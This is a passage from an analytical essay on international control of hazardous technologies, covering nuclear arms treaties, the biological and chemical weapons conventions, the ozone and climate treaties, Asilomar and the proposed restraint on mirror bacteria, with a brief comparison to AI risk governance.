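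The IAEA's rules directed its auditors to declared nuclear material, which they counted correctly, but Iraq had not declared its important work. In 1997 the agency therefore introduced the Additional Protocol, under which states also report on mines, research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more sites, sometimes at two hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to test for traces of nuclear material. More than 140 states have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

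Better detection does not guarantee a response. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's samples revealed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty a decade later and tested a bomb in 2006. Although inspectors had found the violation early, no state was willing to accept the consequences of stopping it. Inspectors had missed Iraq's violation, but when it came to light the Security Council was dealing with a defeated country.

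Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many officials expected in the 1960s, but comparisons across many countries are a better test of how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty contributed. The treaty's promise of disarmament has fared worse. The nuclear powers had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90% of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Walker (2020) argues that nuclear weapons are so embedded in the states that own them that universal disarmament has remained unattainable, which has weakened the treaty's legitimacy.

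Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review the treaty, and any final document needs everyone's agreement. *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) notes that they last agreed on one in 2010. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without one, the third failure in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. Geo News reports that negotiators had already weakened the draft by removing an expression of concern about North Korea's programme and a direct call for American–Russian talks on new limits.

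*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) blames the conference's failure on a single regional issue, Iran, and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such disputes. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, agreed that Iran was a very important reason but said that other sections of the draft were in difficulty too. He called a third consecutive failure "disastrous". That may be too strong, since the treaty and its inspections continue without a final document, and conferences also failed in 1980, 1990 and 2005. The attacks on Iran could matter more. The United States and others pointed to the IAEA board's finding that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, while Iran stressed that two nuclear-armed states had bombed sites under inspection. Governments deciding how much to show inspectors may now worry more about who else will get the information.

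### American and Russian limits

The two largest nuclear powers also limited their own arsenals in a series of agreements that began in 1972. The main agreements show how verification developed.

| Agreement | Main limit | Means of checking | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Freeze on long-range missile launchers | Satellites | Ran to 1977 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Two missile-defence sites each, later one | Satellites | United States withdrew in 2002 |
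| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, and inspections until 2001 | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Satellites, inspections and exchanges of data | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Satellites, up to 18 inspections a year and exchanges of data | Expired in February 2026 |

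Satellites were enough to verify the early agreements because missile silos are large and do not move. In 1983, American analysts also used them to find the clearest Soviet violation, a giant radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union admitted the breach six years later and dismantled the radar.

Counting warheads is harder, since one missile can carry several and satellite images can't show how many are inside. Under New START, an inspector could pick a missile at a base and ask to see its front section. The hosts covered the warheads first, so the inspector could count them without learning how they were built. This addressed Coe and Vaynman's problem of revealing enough but not too much. It helped that each side already knew where the other's silos were, and that submarines at sea stayed hidden.

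The United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty by testing a forbidden missile from 2008 onwards, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had ended seven years before the alleged tests began. They covered only listed sites, so they might not have detected the missile, but their end left the two governments arguing over intelligence that neither would publish in full.

Arms control only partly explains the large cuts in nuclear weapons since the 1980s. The end of the Cold War removed much of the reason for having so many, and in 1991 the American and Soviet leaders withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty or inspections. The treaties let each side see that the other's long-range forces were shrinking too. When relations worsened, the checks broke down before the limits did. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed,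 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 over American support for Ukraine and stopped sending data, though both sides said they still observed the numerical limits.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without binding limits on their nuclear arsenals for the first time in more than half a century. President Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year. President Trump called the treaty a "bad deal" and wanted a new one that included China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes the American official Thomas DiNanno, who said that a treaty with only one nuclear power made no sense given China's growing arsenal and Russia's short-range weapons, which New START did not cover. Russia replied that Britain and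 France should then take part too.

A warhead limit is much harder to set for three countries than for two with equal arsenals. The United States and Russia each have about 4,000 warheads, while China has more than 600 and may have 1,000 by 2030. An equal limit would require either deep American and Russian cuts or allowing China to expand its arsenal several times over. In late September, negotiations had still not begun. The Kremlin expected them to take a long time once they did (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

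On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement included no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). They also set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). However, Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. This could be a change in policy or just an omission from a short text.

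The three also repeated a sentence from Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 summit, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the original with helping create the conditions for the INF Treaty and START I. But Russia and the other four recognised nuclear powers endorsed the same words in January 2022, and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the next month. The sentence seems to have helped in the 1980s because both leaders were already looking for a deal.

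Critics see the end of these treaties as the failure of arms control. Deudney argues in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* that the measures had worked but states failed to maintain them. He is right about the limits, which both sides say they observed until the end. But protection against a state risk has to last, and none of the agreements in the table outlasted the political conditions that produced it.

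### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents except in types and amounts that they can justify for peaceful purposes. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Members also agreed to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories from 1987, but many never send one.

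Governments accepted such a weak treaty partly because they thought biological weapons had little value. President Nixon had closed the American programme in 1969 after advisers told him that the weapons were unreliable and that nuclear weapons could deter attacks. Britain, which proposed the treaty, did not think inspectors could verify compliance. Apart from the dual-use problem, verification is hard because a state can destroy its stocks and grow new ones within weeks from a small sample.

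The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary states of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it violated the treaty almost at once. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, alongside its military laboratories. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The convention did not provide for inspections, so neither side could have proved them wrong.

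The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 aroused suspicion, but proof of the wider Soviet biological weapons programme came only from defectors, the first in 1989. In 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its sites. Disputes over access ended the visits within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories to the experts.

These revelations led members to negotiate a protocol from 1995 to 2001 that would require declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the text. Its negotiators argued that the visits would expose secrets of American biodefence and of the drug industry without catching a determined cheat. Supporters thought even imperfect visits would make cheating harder and more expensive. Both sides could be right. A visit that finds nothing proves little, but a programme subject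 to visits would have to be smaller or better hidden than Biopreparat was.

Members returned to verification in 2022, when they created a working group on strengthening the convention. In December 2024 the group failed to agree even on two supporting bodies, one to advise on science and one to promote cooperation. Trump told the UN in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban with an AI verification system, but he gave few details. The convention still has only a handful of permanent staff. Members must hold their next review conference by the end of 2027.

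### A chemical ban with inspectors

In 1925, states agreed not to use chemical weapons in war, but many reserved the right to retaliate, and all could still make the weapons. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s with little punishment. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, banned the weapons altogether. It has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt and North Korea have done neither.

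The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members declare their stocks and production plants, and inspectors watch them being dismantled. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical factories that handle substances of concern. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another country at short notice, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's council can stop it. No member has ever demanded one. Large chemical companies helped design the factory inspections and supported the treaty, whereas the American drug industry opposed the proposed verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention.

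Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Destroying them took much longer than planned, partly because communities near the American plants worried about pollution. The United States destroyed the last of the declared weapons in July 2023. The OPCW had confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had finished destroying its share, about 40,000 tonnes. Six months later, attackers in Salisbury, England, used Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet origin, against a former Russian spy. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. As with Iraq's uranium, inspectors had verified the stocks Russia declared but could say much less about any it had not declared.

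Syria tested the Chemical Weapons Convention more severely. In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people; the US government estimated about 1,400. Under threat of American air strikes, and after a deal between the United States and Russia, Syria joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Ships had carried away the last of the declared weapons by June 2014, but the government had kept others back. International investigators held it responsible for a sarin attack in 2017 that killed about 90 people, and for several attacks with chlorine, a common industrial chemical.

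Russia then used its veto to end the joint UN-OPCW team that had assigned blame. OPCW members gave the organisation power to name attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The Syrian government continued to deny everything, and inspectors gained wide access only after it fell in December 2024. The OPCW has since said that more than 100 sites may have been involved in chemical weapons work.

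### What inspection adds

Only the chemical weapons convention has inspectors, but timing may also explain why it led to the destruction of the world's declared stockpiles while the biological weapons convention was violated on an enormous scale. States agreed to the biological ban during the Cold War and the chemical ban just after it, and by 1990 Washington and Moscow had already decided to destroy most of their chemical weapons. Comparing individual states separates the effects of inspection and timing somewhat better.

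| Weapons | Value to the state | Outside inspection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American biological | Low, according to Nixon's advisers | None | Programme closed and stocks destroyed |
| Soviet biological | High | None | Largest known programme, hidden for nearly 20 years |
| American and Russian chemical | Low by the 1990s | Yes | About 68,000 tonnes destroyed, though Russia probably kept a nerve agent for assassinations |
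| Syrian chemical | High | Yes | Most given up, some kept and used |

The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, but only the Soviet Union cheated on a large scale. So whether leaders want to keep a weapon depends largely on how valuable they think it is. Chemical weapons are of limited use against soldiers with masks and protective suits, which made them easier for the great powers to give up. They were still useful to the Syrian government, which was fighting lightly equipped rebels in towns full of civilians.

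Inspection made more difference to how much a state could keep. Without it, the Soviet Union hid a whole biological weapons industry, while Syria, which was inspected, hid only a remnant of its chemical weapons programme. This comparison is rough, because Syria was much weaker, faced a threat of bombing and had stocks too bulky to move unnoticed. Iraq provides better evidence on biological weapons. UN inspectors there found that the country had imported tonnes of the nutrient used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and in 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin. Inspection can therefore uncover a biological programme, but in Iraq this took four years and a level of access that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated state and that no government has offered voluntarily.

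Inspection also helps states that don't plan to cheat. Because of it, the United States and Russia could each destroy tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agents knowing that the other was doing the same. But inspectors cannot punish violations. They produced strong evidence against both North Korea and Syria, and in each case the response depended on whether powerful states were willing to act together.

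### How the bomb became locked in

Biological and chemical disarmament went much further than nuclear disarmament. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, explains why nuclear weapons proved so hard to eliminate. It gives two reasons for the failure of macrosecuritisation, which means persuading states to treat something as a threat to all humanity that calls for extraordinary measures.

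When the atomic bomb was new, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control or even world government, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, countries had built armed forces, alliances and strategies around the weapon, which made it hard to give up. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but has become hard to change by the time people agree on its dangers.

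The other reason is that many people believe nuclear weapons make major wars rarer but far more destructive when deterrence fails. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" because people now alive receive most of the benefit, while much of the expected harm falls on later generations. In surveys, Americans and Russians rate the probability of nuclear war surprisingly high. But they tend to think it is distant and that they can do little about it, so governments attend to other problems, and each later government has the same reason to wait.

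Some invented numbers illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there would be a 2% chance each year of a great war killing 50 million people, and that with them there is a 0.1% chance each year of a war killing 5 billion. The weapons would raise expected deaths from 1 million to 5 million a year. But a leader in office for eight years would have a 15% chance of facing a great war without them and only a 0.8% chance with them. Keeping the weapons can look sensible to a leader who cares mainly about those eight years.

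The argument depends on nuclear weapons really preventing major wars. Many scholars think they do, but there is only one history since 1945 to examine, and trade, alliances and memories of the last world war may also have kept the peace. Lock-in, however, requires only that leaders believe nuclear weapons prevent such wars.

The claim about timing is only partly right. Deudney finds that ideas of transforming world order to control the bomb dominated debate from 1945 to about 1960, and flourished before states had built large arsenals. The alarm therefore came early and then faded, even though researchers did not describe nuclear winter until the 1980s. The Baruch Plan also failed while the institutions around the bomb were still small, so rivalry explains the start of the arms race better than lock-in, which cannot explain it.

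Institutions alone do not make a weapon permanent. Nixon closed the American biological weapons programme after a quarter of a century, when it had its own laboratories and people had built careers in it. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, once its leaders saw little use for them. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) describes real disarmament as the unmaking of a whole system of materials, skills, meanings and institutions. That would be a huge task for the United States or Russia. But the American biological and South African cases suggest that governments can manage it when they stop believing that the weapon protects them, so belief in deterrence probably does more than institutions to keep weapons in place.

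### Does the argument extend to geoengineering and AI?

The same article argues that climate engineering is likely to share these features. Solar geoengineering would reduce global heating, a continuing harm, but would add a yearly chance of termination shock. Because that chance might be small, governments could keep spraying and emitting greenhouse gases, which would make an eventual breakdown worse.

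This part of the analogy works well, with one large difference. A nuclear power that disarms alone may feel exposed to its rivals, whereas a country that gradually reduces spraying gives its enemies no military advantage. Parker and Irvine's proposal to wind a programme down over decades is therefore more realistic than a similar plan for nuclear deterrence, provided that emissions have fallen enough. Governments also know about termination shock before anyone has deployed the technology at scale, so they could require a plan for ending it before it begins, which nobody had the chance to do with nuclear weapons.

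The article extends the argument to AI more cautiously. Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung argue that aligning AI with human aims may be a long and untidy process rather than a single success, and even a solution might not last. Advanced AI might then not be the transition risk that many people see it as, and the danger in each period could look small enough to accept. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to kill everyone, describe companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top one explodes, and nobody knows where the top is.

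AI resembles the early atomic bomb in that people disagree deeply about the threat while companies and states build around the technology. Competition adds pressure, as it did in 1945. The argument about deterrence applies less well to AI. Nuclear weapons are supposed to protect people without being used, but AI's benefits come from constant use by hospitals and software companies as well as armies. These users would benefit from AI even if they had no rivals, which could make it harder to give up than the bomb. However, most uses of AI do not depend on the most dangerous systems, so governments might restrict those systems without asking people to abandon the rest.

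The time scale may matter most when comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Lock-in is a theory of how people come to live with a small danger for generations. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected the yearly risk from AI to rise about thirtyfold after 2030. If they are right, governments may not have time to repeat the nuclear pattern, in which each one left the decision to the next.

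## Case histories of pollution and hazardous research

Leaders keep nuclear weapons largely because they believe the weapons protect them. People value refrigerants, fossil fuels and laboratory techniques for more ordinary reasons, such as profit, comfort and discovery, so giving them up mostly means losing money or time. The size of that loss varies enormously. Governments replaced the main ozone-destroying gases at modest expense, but three decades of climate treaties have not clearly made global emissions fall.

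### How the Montreal Protocol worked

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, in which they agreed to cooperate on research but not to cut CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported severe springtime ozone loss over Antarctica. When negotiators met in Montreal in September 1987, nobody had yet proved that CFCs were the cause.

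The gases were easier to regulate because few companies made them. Governments could regulate a few dozen factories instead of hundreds of millions of refrigerator owners, and one American firm, DuPont, produced about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont had dropped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, but in 1986 it said that they could be ready in about five years if rules created a market. The prospect of a treaty therefore helped to produce substitutes, which in turn made the treaty affordable. Large firms also stood to gain by replacing a cheap product with a more expensive one that fewer competitors could make.

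The first targets were modest, requiring rich countries to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by about 1999. Members also agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling CFCs to them or importing their refrigerators and other products containing the gases.

Scott Barrett considers these trade limits central to the treaty's success because they made joining more attractive as more countries joined. Suppose that replacing CFCs costs a country $5 million, and that losing this trade with the whole world would cost it $15 million. If the loss grows in proportion to the share of the market inside the treaty, joining saves the country money once members make up more than a third of the market. The protocol could take effect only after countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so outsiders already faced strong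 pressure to join when it did.

Poorer countries got ten extra years to make the cuts, but China and India still stayed out, arguing that rich countries had caused the problem. In 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the fund's projects, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*.

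Members also tightened the targets as the science and the substitutes improved. In 1990 they agreed that rich countries would stop making CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries followed in 2010. Faster cuts to a gas the treaty already covers bind every member without new ratification, which saves years, but adding a gas requires an amendment that each country must accept. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes how the controls spread from CFCs to the HCFCs that first replaced them, which also damage ozone. In 2016, the Kigali Amendment added HFCs, later substitutes that spare the ozone layer but trap a lot of heat. Every country has now joined the original protocol, and members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

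### The CFC-11 emissions of 2018

The case of CFC-11 tested whether members of the Montreal Protocol could detect cheating. Countries had reported almost no production of the gas for years. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues at NOAA, the American agency that monitors the oceans and atmosphere, reported that its concentration in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again. Because the concentration was still falling, scientists could detect the cheating only by knowing how fast it should have fallen.

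Investigators from a campaign group then found foam makers in China who admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the increase in global CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Chinese authorities stepped up enforcement, and by that year global emissions had returned to about their level before the increase.

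Atmospheric measurements thus provided a check that did not depend on any government's honesty. But detection took about five years and relied on stations that happened to be downwind. Monitoring elsewhere was too sparse to locate the rest of the increase.

Gaps in monitoring coverage remain. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing. At a meeting in Kigali that November, members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on terms for the host countries. They also faced another mismatch between reports and measurements, for the potent greenhouse gas HFC-23. The Ozone Secretariat reports that they asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their data voluntarily.

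Funding has also fallen. Members gave the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years. The previous three-year total was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The treaty's technical panel had estimated that $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion was needed, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026), so the new sum covers 41% to 57% of the need. The secretariat calls it adequate, and it may be if poorer countries can meet their targets for less than the panel expected. But the margin looks small for a treaty whose funding helped win over China and India.

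### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Scientists assess the ozone layer for the treaty every four years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports the 2022 assessment's projection that, with current policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) puts the recovery of the Antarctic hole later, in the 2070s. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

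The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor measure of the treaty's effect, because weather can hide the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since the early 1990s, according to WMO (2026). A strong ring of winds around Antarctica then made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. Paul Newman, who led the "world avoided" simulation, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels (NOAA, 2026).

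The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) report that actual emissions are much higher than negotiators assumed. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. The protocol's members have closed similar gaps before, but an industry now depends on these chemicals.

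### What Kyoto borrowed, and why it achieved less

Climate negotiators copied much of the design of the ozone treaties. They began with a framework convention in 1992 and followed it with the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. As in the Montreal Protocol, rich countries accepted binding targets first, and the treaty weighted gases by the harm they do and took effect only after enough large emitters had ratified it. Industrial countries promised to cut their average emissions in 2008–2012 to about 5% below the 1990 level. The negotiators left out Montreal's limits on trade with non-members.

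In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that did not also commit developing countries to limits. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. A country that missed its Kyoto target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%. Barrett pointed out that a country could escape this penalty by refusing a new target or leaving the protocol. Canada, which was far above its target, left in 2012.

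All 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first period met their targets, some by buying credits from others. Much of the fall in their emissions came from the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe after communism, which had nothing to do with the treaty. The world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. Kyoto had little effect on the total because the countries with the fastest-growing emissions had no targets and the United States, the largest emitter of the 1990s, had stayed out.

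The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributed the different results of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols to what each treaty offered the United States. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), he compared estimates made around the time of the two decisions.

| American action | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal cuts, with other members | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
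| Montreal cuts, alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion |
| Kyoto cuts, with other members | $12 billion | $325 billion |
| Kyoto cuts, alone | None | $325 billion |

On these figures the United States would have gained by giving up CFCs even if nobody else had. Most of the estimated benefit came from skin cancer deaths prevented up to 2165. For Kyoto to break even, the estimate of avoided damage would have had to be 27 times as high. Barrett also compares enforcement, arguing that outsiders could believe the threat of a trade ban on CFCs because it cost members little. Fossil energy goes into almost everything people buy, so a trade ban covering all those goods would have hurt the countries imposing it. The European Union introduced a limited alternative in 2026, a charge on the emissions from producing imported steel, cement and a few other goods.

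The climate half of Sunstein's table is open to challenge because it relies on an early economic model that put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at a few dollars. The US Environmental Protection Agency put it at $190 in 2023. At that figure, Kyoto's cuts could have been worth making for the world as a whole, though the incentive problem would remain because most of the benefit would still go to other countries. The table also treats costs as fixed, which is a weakness because the history of CFC substitutes suggests that the expectation of rules can lower them. The same may be true of energy. Solar capacity has grown seven times faster than expected since 2015, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026).

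The Kigali Amendment applies Montreal's methods to HFCs, which are greenhouse gases. HFCs have few producers and workable substitutes, the fund pays poorer countries to switch, and members will restrict trade in them with non-members from 2033. The US Senate, which had unanimously opposed Kyoto's approach, approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27 in 2022. WMO counts 164 ratifications. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and that almost all members have met their first targets. Full compliance could avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. Climate change as a subject therefore did not by itself prevent a treaty like Montreal. The cost of replacing fossil fuels and the number of people who burn them seem to have mattered more.

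### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated national targets with pledges that countries write themselves. Each country submits a new pledge every five years. Members share the goal of keeping warming well below 2 °C while trying to limit it to 1.5 °C. They must report on their progress, but there is no penalty for missing a pledge. These terms made joining easier, so developing countries accepted commitments that they had refused at Kyoto.

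The Paris Agreement has no trade limits or penalties, so it does little to discourage countries from leaving. It had 195 parties, including the European Union, until the United States left in January 2026. No other country had left by then. Scripps News reports that the Trump administration is also working to take the United States out of UN climate work altogether.

Global emissions in 2025 were an estimated 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about 0.1 billion less than in 2024. Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026) explains that this does not show that emissions have peaked, because a decline in emissions from land, partly due to fewer wildfires, offset a slight rise in emissions from fossil fuels. The change is also smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

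The UN Environment Programme's latest assessment still projects 2.8 °C of warming by 2100 under current policies. It projects 2.6 °C if countries keep their pledges and continue with similar efforts, up from the 2.3 to 2.5 °C projected in 2025. To return to 1.5 °C by 2100 with the smallest overshoot the assessment considers feasible, the world would have to cut emissions by 18% between 2025 and 2030. The pledges amount to a cut of 5% to 8%, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The gap between countries' pledges and what their policies would deliver narrowed in 2026, mainly because the assessment stopped counting the American pledge.

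The Paris Agreement's effect is hard to determine. Projections of warming by 2100 have fallen since 2015, when they were about 3 to 3.5 °C. Solar panels and batteries have become far cheaper over the same period, partly because of national subsidies that began before the agreement. The pledges probably encouraged some of the investment in these technologies, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

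### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, which they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and he postponed the work. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking biologists everywhere to hold off from experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and from experiments that would combine bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses. The request had no legal force, but no violation ever came to light.

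About 140 people, nearly all biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to replace the pause with precautions that increased with the estimated risk. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and laboratories kept at low air pressure, and biological ones, mainly weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The most dangerous experiments would stay off limits. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they might be liable for any harm, which seems to have made agreement easier.

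In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into rules for the researchers it funded. The rules did not bind private companies, and Genentech, the first firm founded on the new technique, had opened two months earlier. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing commercial and scientific rivals to copy the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, and then destroyed the results.

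Experiments gradually reduced the fear of recombinant DNA. In 1979, for instance, NIH researchers gave mice *E. coli* carrying the DNA of a mouse virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began relaxing its rules around the same time. Researchers have since used the technique to make insulin, vaccines and many other medicines without causing a known epidemic.

The scientists at Asilomar acted before anyone was hurt, and they later loosened the rules as evidence came in. Admirers regard the episode as proof that scientists can restrain themselves. But the pause lasted only seven months and affected a few kinds of experiment, so the scientists who observed it gave up little. James Watson, who signed the letter calling for the pause, came to think that the alarm had been a mistake. That judgement relies on hindsight, since nobody had the evidence in 1974. Still,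 the small hazard limits what the episode can prove, because the precautions never had to prevent a disaster.

Another criticism concerns the question the meeting addressed. Its organisers left out biological warfare and the genetic alteration of people, and concentrated on preventing escapes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and to lift it. The historian Susan Wright argued that defining the problem as one of containment kept it under biologists' control and helped them avoid legislation. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and passed none.

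Asilomar's omission of warfare looks serious now, although a broader agenda might have prevented any agreement in a meeting of less than four days. Soviet biologists attended, and the secret Soviet weapons programme went on to use genetic engineering to make bacteria that resisted antibiotics. Better laboratory safety could not have addressed that. There is also some evidence that ordinary citizens could have handled decisions about genetic engineering. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board allowed the research under conditions slightly stricter than those of the NIH.

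Self-restraint by a profession is also subject to the weakest-link problem. In 2015 an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies before the safety questions were settled. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison.

### Holding back from mirror life

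In a 2024 paper, 38 scientists went further than Asilomar by proposing that nobody create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed that they would be safe. They also asked funders not to support work with that aim. Some had a personal stake, including the first author, Katarzyna Adamala, who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

Biologists discussed the question in February 2025 at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, then at the Pasteur Institute in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. The same year, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, an advisory body, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Neither the meetings nor the recommendation binds laboratories or governments. The Biological Weapons Convention covers mirror bacteria made as weapons, but no international law seems to prohibit building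 a mirror cell for science.

The scientists agree more about the mirror bacterium itself than about the steps leading to it. Mirror-image proteins could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can already produce short ones. A mirror ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins in a cell, would make longer ones much easier to manufacture, but it would also solve one of the hardest problems in building a mirror bacterium. If a rule prohibited only the complete cell, anyone willing to break it could use what was learned from the ribosome, while an earlier limit would give up medical benefits. Ting Zhu objects to broad restrictions because of this tradeoff.

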